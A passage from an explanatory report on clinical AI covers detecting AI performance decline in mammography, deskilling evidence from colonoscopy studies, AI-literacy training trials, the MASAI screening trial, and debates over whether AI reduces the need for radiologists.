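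n = [1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86

The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. At 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, it takes about 14,300 examinations to include 86 cancers. A program that screens 20,000 women a year would take almost nine months to do that many.

This calculation is optimistic because it treats the 90 percent as known exactly. If the program had to estimate it from an earlier period of the same length, it would need about 199 cancers in each period, or some 33,000 examinations. To detect the same fall in a group that makes up a tenth of the women, even if the 90 percent were known exactly, it would need to screen about 143,000 women, which would take seven years. A sudden breakdown, such as a fall to 60 percent, would be much easier to spot and would show up after about a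 dozen cancers.

The screening program also has to count the cancers that the AI missed. If a radiologist reads every mammogram, she will soon catch some of them, but those she also misses are found only when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, perhaps two years later. Until then, the AI's sensitivity will look better than it is.

If the AI clears some mammograms without a radiologist, the program also loses early evidence of the AI's errors, because any cancer among those women stays hidden until follow-up. Physician review therefore supplies data on how often the AI fails, a benefit that the earlier arithmetic about catching errors left out. Radiologists could provide this data by reading a random sample of the cleared mammograms instead of every one, but the sample would have to be large because cancer is so rare in this group.

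### What physicians ask for and what hospitals do

At the May 2026 meeting where it adopted Ic-147, the German Medical Assembly also passed resolution Ic-10, by 195 votes to 2 with 8 abstentions. The resolution, *Qualitätsstandards für Studien zu KI-Anwendungen in der Medizin* (Bundesärztekammer, 2026), calls for prospective clinical studies of any AI that supports, influences or prepares a decision about diagnosis or treatment. It says randomized trials should be the rule where patients could feel the effects. Developers should have their systems validated before use on independent data that includes the relevant patient groups, and studies should examine automation bias and measure outcomes that matter to patients. The delegates feared that heavily advertised AI could become standard care without good evidence, and that this would be hard to undo.

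Epic's first sepsis model would have failed this standard, since hospitals used it for about three years before anyone outside the company validated it. The second version has had outside validation, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. Ic-10 mainly covers studies, with little on who should keep measuring a system once it is in routine use.

The AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) gives physicians questions to ask before they adopt a tool, covering its purpose, data, risks, performance, and fit with daily work. The questions include whether the developer or the hospital will watch for drift, and how physicians will hear about updates. Warning signs include a claim of "no notable biases" without results by patient group, and the word "validated" without any explanation of how. The guide sets no minimum standard, and a small practice still has to take the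 developer's word for most of the answers.

Published evidence is often too limited to reveal a system's weaknesses either. Lunde found only three authorized devices that had been tested on patient outcomes. Even in eye imaging, one of the better-studied fields, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists published evidence from after launch for the systems IDx-DR and Retmarker, but none for at least a dozen others.

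Most US hospitals say they do some testing themselves. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey that asked hospitals using predictive models how many of those models they had evaluated on their own data.

| Type of evaluation | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
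| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| After launch | 79% | 58% |

Testing has become more thorough since 2023, when 63 percent of hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. But only 51 percent of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and those that test their software may have been more likely to respond. Between 15 and 21 percent of respondents, depending on the question, did not know whether their hospital had done the testing. The survey didn't cover how good the tests were or what hospitals did with the results.

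DiMe's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) concludes that most health systems are not equipped for continuous monitoring. This is compatible with the survey's 79 percent, because a hospital that had checked a model once after launch could answer yes. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

Small hospitals are the least able to find a system's weaknesses early. Of independent hospitals, 41 percent had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76 percent of those in a larger system. More staff and money would help, but small hospitals would still have too few patients. A hospital that screens 2,000 women a year would need about seven years to reach 14,300 examinations, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the software several times. Such hospitals can detect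 a gradual decline only by pooling their results with others that use the same version.

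## Whether AI erodes clinical skill and what training can do

A hospital can learn from pooled results that its software has got worse, but only after many patients have had wrong answers. Until then, those patients depend on a physician noticing the error, which takes much the same skill as doing the task herself. If AI does the task for her every day, she may lose the skill she needs to check the AI's work.

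Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician once had, and never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire one because AI did the work from the start. The difference matters for training because a physician who has lost a skill may recover it with practice, while a trainee who never had it may not realize anything is missing. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) reviews the usual explanations for deskilling. Skills can fade from lack of practice, but a physician who still sees plenty of cases can also come to rely on the software until her work consists mostly of approving its output.

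Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI system that advises on antibiotics for sepsis. Some expected deskilling or automation bias, and one could imagine that "people might stop reasoning for themselves". A few said they would question their own competence if the AI disagreed with them, much as the participants in the heart-sound experiment did. Seven interviews can't show whether anyone's skill has declined. To find out, researchers have to measure how physicians perform without AI, before and after they start using it.

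### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known measurement of AI's effect on clinical skill comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel, looks for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) and removes them. Detection software analyzes the camera's video and marks possible polyps. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer cancers later.

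Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that installed AI software for colonoscopy in November and December 2021. As part of a trial, the centers used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after, when the same endoscopists were using AI on other days. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after installation to give everyone time to get used to the software.

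The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the AI software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterward. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. If the two groups of patients were comparable, 60 more patients in every 1,000 had an adenoma that went undetected.

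On days with the software switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients. That was 2.9 points higher than the 22.4 percent they found without it after installation, but 3.1 points lower than the rate before installation, although the latter difference could be due to chance. Data from only the months after installation would show the increase but not the possible decline.

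Skill loss among endoscopists who use AI would cast some doubt on the evidence that detection software works. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the same endoscopists worked both with and without AI in those trials, they may have done worse than usual without it, and part of the measured gain would reflect that decline rather than a benefit from the software.

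### Other reasons for the fall

The Polish study didn't randomly assign endoscopists to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and older people have more adenomas. The endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 percent of younger ones. For age alone to explain the fall in detection, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, and a three-year drop in the median suggests a much smaller change. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas than women, which should have raised the detection rate. When the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was installed.

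Workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time looking. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on how long each endoscopist took to withdraw the camera, which is when most of the inspection happens. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. It also reports a search for direct evidence that AI causes deskilling, which found only this study.

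A few people also account for much of the fall. The five female endoscopists' detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change that could be chance. The center with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, also had the largest drop. After a few unusually good months, detection rates tend to return to normal, with or without AI. That could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but it explains the fall in the overall average only if the group as a whole was lucky in the first period.

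The missed adenomas may have been mostly the less dangerous ones. Endoscopists found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy in both periods. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the data are compatible with the rate falling or rising by about half.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practiced for 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when detection software was running. Refresher courses would do little for an endoscopist who has become less attentive. She needs a reason to look carefully again, such as regular figures on her own detection rate.

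### Norway, after the software was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

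| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six who had done more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, but the experienced ones did not. Once they stopped using the software, neither group's performance differed significantly from its baseline, though three of the six experienced endoscopists got worse and three got better.

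The two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, may both be right despite their seemingly contradictory results, because they tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may wear off once endoscopists stop using the software. The Polish situation is the relevant one for physician review, since a physician who checks AI output normally works with AI every day.

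The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the results are compatible with a lasting drop from 28 to about 23 percent. The researchers didn't count polyps under 5 millimeters, so they would have missed a decline if endoscopists who are used to AI overlook mainly small ones. The less experienced endoscopists had more than a year between the first and third phases, and what they learned in that time may have hidden some decline. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI also held steady.

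Both studies measured how well endoscopists search unaided, which is probably related to how well they notice the software's errors, but neither tested that directly. In the mammography experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, so physicians who lose skill would probably catch fewer errors. But skill alone isn't enough, since participants in the heart-sound experiment kept theirs and still deferred to a failing AI.

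### Trainees who start with AI

There is even less evidence on never-skilling, but the little from colonoscopy is mildly encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared the later independent work of six endoscopists, some of whom had trained with detection software. Those who had trained with it had better quality measures, but with only six people, one or two talented trainees in the AI group could produce that result.

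Software that marks polyps may teach beginners what to look for, but it may also teach them to wait for the mark. The results from Pedersen's less experienced endoscopists don't settle which happens, since each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began and had presumably learned to search without help. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trainees need about 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. Nobody knows whether a colonoscopy done with AI counts fully toward those totals. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign complete beginners to train with or without the software and then test all of them without it.

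Skill could be harder to preserve in diagnosis than in colonoscopy. An endoscopist using detection software still steers the camera and looks at the bowel wall, so she practices most of the task. A resident who asks an LLM for a differential diagnosis can skip the whole task. If she has never had to work out why a patient with chest pain might have uneven pulses, she won't have her own expectation to compare with the LLM's list.

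### Skills that medicine can afford to lose

Physicians have lost skills before, and patients were often better off. Few people want physicians to go back to counting blood cells through a microscope. Perhaps the fall in unaided polyp detection won't matter either, because nobody will search for polyps without AI. That depends on whether physicians still need the skill to check the AI, to work when it is down, or to treat patients it can't handle.

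Checking the software's work takes two skills. When the software marks a spot, the endoscopist has to tell a polyp from a fold or a bubble. To find a polyp that the software missed, she has to search the rest of the bowel wall unaided. She could lose her ability to search and still be good at dismissing false alarms, but she would then fail to catch the errors that leave adenomas in the patient. By contrast, a laboratory can test a blood-count machine with samples of known composition, so physicians don't have to count cells to know that it works.

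Outages are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the software is off for a share *s* of colonoscopies, changes detection by *g* percentage points when it is on, and lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. Compared with never having had it, the average change is

average change = (1 − s) × g − s × 6

| Assumed effect with AI on | The software raises average detection if it is off for |
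|---|---|
| Gain of 8.1 points, as in the randomized trials | less than 57% of colonoscopies |
| Gain of 2.1 points, if 6 of those 8.1 reflect a decline without AI | less than 26% |
| Loss of 3.1 points, as in Poland | no value: it lowers detection even if always on |

A clinic whose software fails on one day in a hundred could therefore accept some deskilling, provided that the software improves detection when it is on. The Polish figures raise doubt about that improvement. Lost skill also matters more during an outage for some tasks than for others. A laboratory can send a blood sample elsewhere, but a patient halfway through a colonoscopy needs an endoscopist who can finish it without the software.

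The strongest reason for physicians to keep their unaided skills is that AI handles some patients badly. About 13 percent of the patients in the Norwegian study had inflammatory bowel disease, in which early cancerous changes can look different from ordinary polyps. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the software's training images may not have covered these changes, so the endoscopist has to rely on her own eyes. Designs that send only the doubtful cases to physicians make these skills harder to keep, because they take away the routine cases that would have kept physicians in practice. Trainees also lose the chance to learn what normal looks like.

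Every physician who signs off on an AI's output needs enough skill to recognize when it might be wrong, but hospitals don't need every physician to keep every skill. A few people who regularly read scans unaided could cover outages and provide the independent second reading that earlier sections recommended.

Germenis makes a different objection, that an old skill can survive intact and still be of little use. Medicine increasingly sorts patients by molecular markers and computed risk, often with AI, and the resulting groups may not match the diseases that physicians learned to recognize. Suppose software puts two women with the same breast cancer diagnosis into different groups because it predicts that only one of them will respond to a drug. An oncologist who can easily make the diagnosis cannot use that knowledge to check the grouping. Germenis concludes that testing whether clinicians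 can still work without AI is not enough. Training would also have to test whether they can explain why patients with one diagnosis now belong in different groups.

### What physicians would have to learn

Medical associations usually call the new knowledge AI literacy or AI competence. Much of it is about how AI systems fail, and Epic's first sepsis model would make a good teaching case.

Physicians also must know how to read validation data. A teacher could give residents the sensitivity and specificity that a developer reports for its tool, tell them how common the disease is in their own department, and ask how many of every 100 flags will be correct. The residents could then compare the developer's definition of the disease with the one they use on the ward.

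Checking whether an AI's output is plausible is a skill, and so is talking to patients about AI. A patient may want to know what the software contributed, whether the physician agrees with it, and what would have happened without it. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) also want clinicians to understand how their patients' data will be protected and to make sure that any tool in routine use has regulatory approval.

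A physician could learn all of this about AI in a weekend and still fail to notice a wrong diagnosis, because noticing one requires her to know medicine and keep practicing it.

### Practicing without the answer

The simplest exercise is to have trainees commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Although answering first did not make physicians more accurate in the experiments described earlier, it makes trainees do the reasoning themselves every time and gives supervisors a record of what the trainees thought before the software influenced them. Budzyń and colleagues list this kind of cognitive forcing as a possible remedy for deskilling, but they did not test it.

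Another common suggestion is that physicians work some sessions without AI. After AI was installed in the Polish study, however, endoscopists still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47 percent) without it. If AI caused their decline, working without it almost half the time did not prevent it. Unaided sessions may help only if someone measures the results and shows them to the physician.

If an endoscopist's true detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, she would need about 420 unaided colonoscopies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. This estimate uses the same method as the earlier calculation for breast screening. The endoscopists in Poland averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months after AI was installed. A department could detect a decline across its staff within months, but detecting one in most individuals would take years.

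Planting errors in practice cases gives trainees quicker feedback. If a teacher includes ten wrong AI answers among 50 cases, trainees learn the same afternoon how many errors they caught and how many correct answers they rejected. The errors should include omissions, such as a treatment plan with no follow-up test.

In 2025, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published DEFT-AI, a method for supervising trainees who use AI with real patients. The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on how to use AI. If a resident told her supervisor that a woman with chest pain had a pulmonary embolism and that an LLM agreed, he would ask how she reached that diagnosis and what she typed into the LLM. He would then ask which findings support the diagnosis and which count against it, such as the difference in blood pressure between the patient's arms. His feedback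 would cover her reasoning, including when she stopped looking for alternatives. He might teach her how an aortic dissection presents and recommend that next time she ask the LLM what else could explain the case instead of whether she is right.

This resembles the questioning that good supervisors already do on ward rounds, so a hospital could start right away. It depends on supervisors who can spot the LLM's mistakes and have time to ask questions. Today's supervisors learned medicine without LLMs. If never-skilling is real, their successors will be less able to teach this way. A hospital with fewer training posts would also have less supervised practice to offer.

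### What trials of training have measured

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, that ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), specified at least ten hours of training for every participant in using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS, Qazi's university in Lahore, says participants completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to recognize when the AI gets things wrong.

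The researchers then randomly assigned 60 physicians to use either GPT-4o with their usual references or the references alone. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4 percent and those without it averaged 42.6 percent. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, with a plausible range of 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

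In the American trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with little or no training gained only 2 points from GPT-4. The Pakistani trial can't show whether its 20 hours of training account for the larger gain there, because it compared physicians with and without GPT-4o, and both groups had the training. Physicians without AI scored 43 percent in Pakistan and 74 percent in the United States, so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve. The two trials also used different models.

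GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, so the course did not teach them to take all of GPT-4o's good advice. Physicians still outperformed the AI in 31 percent of cases, according to LUMS. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A physician who had never learned to recognize such signs would have added nothing in those cases.

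*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a later trial by the same team, found that planted errors misled physicians who had also taken a 20-hour course. They might have lost more accuracy without the course, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

Other studies have the same gap. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested general practitioners and internists from several countries before and after a course designed for them. The doctors' scores on clinical scenarios rose, and they felt more confident about using AI. The study had no comparison group that skipped the course, so the gain could have come from the AI's help or from having taken a similar test before. Only volunteers who completed both tests were counted, so the sample probably favored the keenest doctors.

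*Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* randomly assigned doctors to two groups. One group had five minutes of training in ChatGPT and then used it to answer questions about childhood asthma. The other had five minutes of training in searching the medical literature and used the internet. The groups differed in both tool and training, so any difference in their answers can't be attributed to the training. The follow-up questionnaire two weeks later covered how well the doctors understood and used ChatGPT, but did not test whether they noticed its errors.

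Surveys suggest that people who know more don't necessarily check AI output more. In *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China*, physicians who had received AI training rated their own AI literacy higher. Their ratings may be accurate, but physicians who rate themselves highly may also check less. *The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, found that people with formal training in research methods were more likely to disclose their AI use consistently, but no more likely to verify its output. Both surveys rely on self-reports.

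Of the interventions described so far, only the traffic-light warnings that Qazi's team showed to physicians clearly reduced the harm from planted errors, and those physicians already had AI training. A hospital that can fund only one measure has better evidence for adding such warnings than for training its staff.

A proper test of training would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign physicians to a course on checking AI or an equally long course on something else, then give both groups the same AI with planted errors. If untrained physicians catch 40 percent of the errors and trained ones catch 60 percent, a trial would need about 97 planted errors in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With three errors per physician, that is 33 physicians in each group, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Qazi's team has already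 run trials of about this size. The researchers should also count how many of the AI's correct answers physicians reject. A second test six months later, partly without AI, would show whether the benefit lasts and whether the physicians' own skills have held up.

### What medical bodies have adopted

Germany's physicians have committed to learning about AI before anyone has settled which training works. At the May 2026 meeting that passed Ic-147, the German Medical Assembly adopted resolution Ic-140 by 169 votes to 24, with 11 abstentions. The resolution, *KI-Kompetenz als ärztliche Kernkompetenz* (Rubenbauer, Botzlar and colleagues, 2026), describes itself as a voluntary commitment by the profession. It calls for AI competence to become part of medical school, specialist training and continuing education, and for physicians always to examine AI recommendations critically.

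The delegates asked the Bundesärztekammer to examine whether it could work with specialist societies and scientific partners to develop a curriculum in "medical AI competence" within twelve months and set up certified continuing-education courses, and whether public funds could pay for them. The resolution therefore doesn't guarantee a curriculum by May 2027, and it sets no required hours or exam. It also supports pilot projects that study AI under real conditions. The Bundesärztekammer could use one to test whether the course helps physicians avoid automation bias, as the resolution says they should.

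Specialist societies have moved faster in their own fields. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling in its 2019 guidelines, according to Budzyń and colleagues, and has since published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI in endoscopy. Pedersen and colleagues note that the curriculum covers algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore good advice from AI, as well as over-reliance. The transplant society's position paper calls AI literacy essential, but it only makes recommendations and does not require surgeons to pass a test.

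In Singapore, Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues compared four official documents on AI and medical software with five professional codes of conduct to find risks that these texts don't cover (*Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, 2026). They recommend, among other things, that AI should make clinicians more productive without deskilling them. This is advice from academics to regulators and does not bind medical schools or hospitals.

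In 2025 the assembly called for physicians to maintain the skills they had before AI. The newer Ic-140 asks physicians to learn about AI but does not mention maintaining those skills. A curriculum based only on Ic-140 could teach radiologists how AI image readers fail without ever asking them to read a scan without AI.

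## Whether AI leads to fewer clinicians

Hospitals often buy AI to save physicians' time. Many physicians fear that hospitals will then need fewer of them or value their knowledge less.

### What devaluing medical expertise can mean

A physician who says that AI devalues medical expertise may expect fewer posts, lower pay or status, less authority over decisions, or more cases per physician. These don't have to happen together. For example, a hospital could keep every radiologist but double the number of scans each one reads, and perhaps pay them more.

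Some people who expect the most from AI also expect job losses. Ezekiel Emanuel, who argues that AI alone will outperform physicians at many tasks, predicts "some displacement, absolutely", according to Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026).

Germany's union for employed doctors, the Marburger Bund, passed resolutions on staffing and physicians' authority in November 2025. Under resolution 3 of its *146. Hauptversammlung Beschlüsse* (2025), a hospital that restructures could reduce staff in existing departments only after the new ones had been shown to work and to be lasting. Resolution 5 calls for close checks that employers leave physicians free to make medical decisions without improper economic pressure. Neither resolution mentions AI, but replacing some radiologists with software would also be a restructuring, so under resolution 3 the hospital would first have to show that the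 software works.

Physicians seem almost unanimous that they should have the final say over AI-assisted recommendations. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99 percent of respondents held this view in a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians. The survey is commercial, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Nurses have a claim to authority too, since the critical care nurses quoted earlier counted themselves among those who make the decisions and are accountable for the result.

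The 2025 German Medical Assembly, fearing heavier workloads, demanded that AI not intensify physicians' work. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), former radiologist Jeff Chang says that radiologists burn out because they have more scans to read every year while the payment goes down. Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift, co-founded Rad AI, which sells software to relieve radiologists.

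### Hospital leaders who want to save on radiologists

A few hospital executives say openly that they want to replace physicians. Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. He told a forum in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he proposed having AI read mammograms first and radiologists check only the abnormal ones, which he said could produce "major savings". Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, called the idea "a game-changer".

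David Lubarsky, who heads the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, told the same forum that when his network's AI clears a woman who is not at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if 60 in every 10,000 women screened have breast cancer, software that cleared everyone would be wrong only 60 times in 10,000. But at that cancer rate, the AI would miss about one cancer in 20, which would be very good if its reported error rate is confirmed.

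Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practices in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately harm and kill patients, and that hospitals will gladly cut costs in ways that hurt patients if it is legal. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Both sides have money at stake, since executives pay radiologists' salaries.

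Other employers talk about relief for their staff. The American Hospital Association's *2026 Health Care Workforce Scan Executive Summary* (2025) describes hospitals that use technology to reduce paperwork and give staff more time for patients. But moving a physician's time from paperwork to patients doesn't lower the wage bill, so the hospital has to pay for the software some other way. An essay in Fortune (2026) from Ardent Health, which operates 30 hospitals, suggests that more accurate notes help pay for it because insurers refuse fewer claims.

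### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence on how much work AI can save comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. European screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI.

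In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7.2 percent that scored 10. Radiologists always made the final decision. They could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading.

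*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later added the interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

| | Reading with AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
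| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44.2 percent fewer readings, because more than nine in ten examinations no longer had a second reader. A radiologist still read every woman's mammogram. The trial therefore supports replacing the second human reader with AI, but not Katz's plan, under which nobody would look at the mammograms that the AI cleared. If radiologists had read only the 3,800 examinations that scored 10, twice each, they would have done 7,600 readings instead of 61,248, but no radiologist would have looked at the images of about 49,000 women.

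Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing Katz's plan. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 0.93 to 1.04. But radiologists also read the same mammograms, so the trial couldn't show what happens in a clinic that relies on the AI.

The rise in sensitivity in MASAI is encouraging, but part of it may not benefit patients. Screening found 338 of about 420 known cancers with AI and 262 of about 355 without it. Sensitivity rises whether the extra cancers would have caused symptoms within two years or were slow ones that would have stayed hidden for longer, or for good. Even if finding the 76 extra cancers had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to 78.4 percent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The rest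 comes from a drop in interval cancers that could be due to chance. Still, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the AI group had no increase in the low-grade early cancers that are least likely to need treatment.

Hernström and colleagues counted readings but did not measure how long they took. A radiologist who knows that no colleague will look at the same images may spend longer on them. Each reading would have to take about 80 percent longer to cancel out the time saved by doing fewer readings, which seems unlikely.

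But although MASAI almost halved the readings, its four screening sites could have done without at most one full-time radiologist. In a separate experiment that *ESR Essentials* describes, radiologists spent about two and a half minutes on each mammogram, with or without AI. At that pace, the 48,444 readings that MASAI saved would have taken about 2,000 hours over the trial's 20 months. If a full-time radiologist works 1,600 hours a year, that is three-quarters of one post, in a trial with 16 radiologists.

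### What mandatory review leaves to save

Screening programs that have only one radiologist read each mammogram can't save labor by dropping a second reading. South Korea's program works this way, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a study there in which radiologists found 13.8 percent more cancers with AI, which may benefit patients.

Most diagnoses also involve only one physician. For these, the time that AI saves on each case is

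minutes saved = *u* − *s* × *c*

where *u* is the number of minutes that the physician would need without AI, *s* is the share of cases that the physician checks, and *c* is the number of minutes per check. In an invented example, a radiologist reads 60 scans a day at five minutes each.

| Arrangement | Scans checked | Minutes per check | Reading time per day | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 5 hours | – |
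| Full check of every scan | 60 | 5 | 5 hours | none |
| Short check of every scan | 60 | 2 | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Full check of doubtful scans | 24 | 5 | 2 hours | 3 hours |

A full check takes as long as reading the scan without AI, so it saves no time. The hospital can save three hours by shortening the checks or by having the radiologist check fewer scans. If the German Medical Assembly's resolution Ic-147 became law, the radiologist could not check fewer scans, so a hospital that had bought the software to save labor would have to shorten each check.

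This conflict is less severe where checking is quicker than doing the work. Before radiotherapy, someone has to outline the tumor and nearby organs on a scan. AI can draw these outlines, and an oncologist can see fairly quickly whether they are in the right place. Among UK cancer centers that use AI for this, 76 percent report a lower workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. But a radiologist has to search a whole scan again to confirm that it shows no cancer.

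AI can also save time on writing. Rad AI's software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, and the company claims this saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. The radiologist still has to read the scan and check the draft.

### Hinton's forecast, ten years later

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, but that "we've got plenty of radiologists already", according to Inside Story.

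The ten years have passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent in that time, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and a fifth of those had been open for more than 60 days. The average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, a large user of medical imaging, has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

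Radiology jobs and pay have therefore increased, but so has the workload. Caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, much faster than the number of radiologists. Heavier workload is the only fear described above that has clearly come true in radiology, and AI is at most part of the reason. The American population has aged, and more people have health insurance. AI tools have also made some imaging faster and cheaper, which encourages physicians to order more of it.

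Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was about how accurately AI would read images, and Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. It has come true for some narrow tasks but not for radiology as a whole. The advice was bad regardless. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so if American hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, there would have been no new radiologists by about 2022, in the middle of a shortage. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that similar predictions may now put medical students off the specialty.

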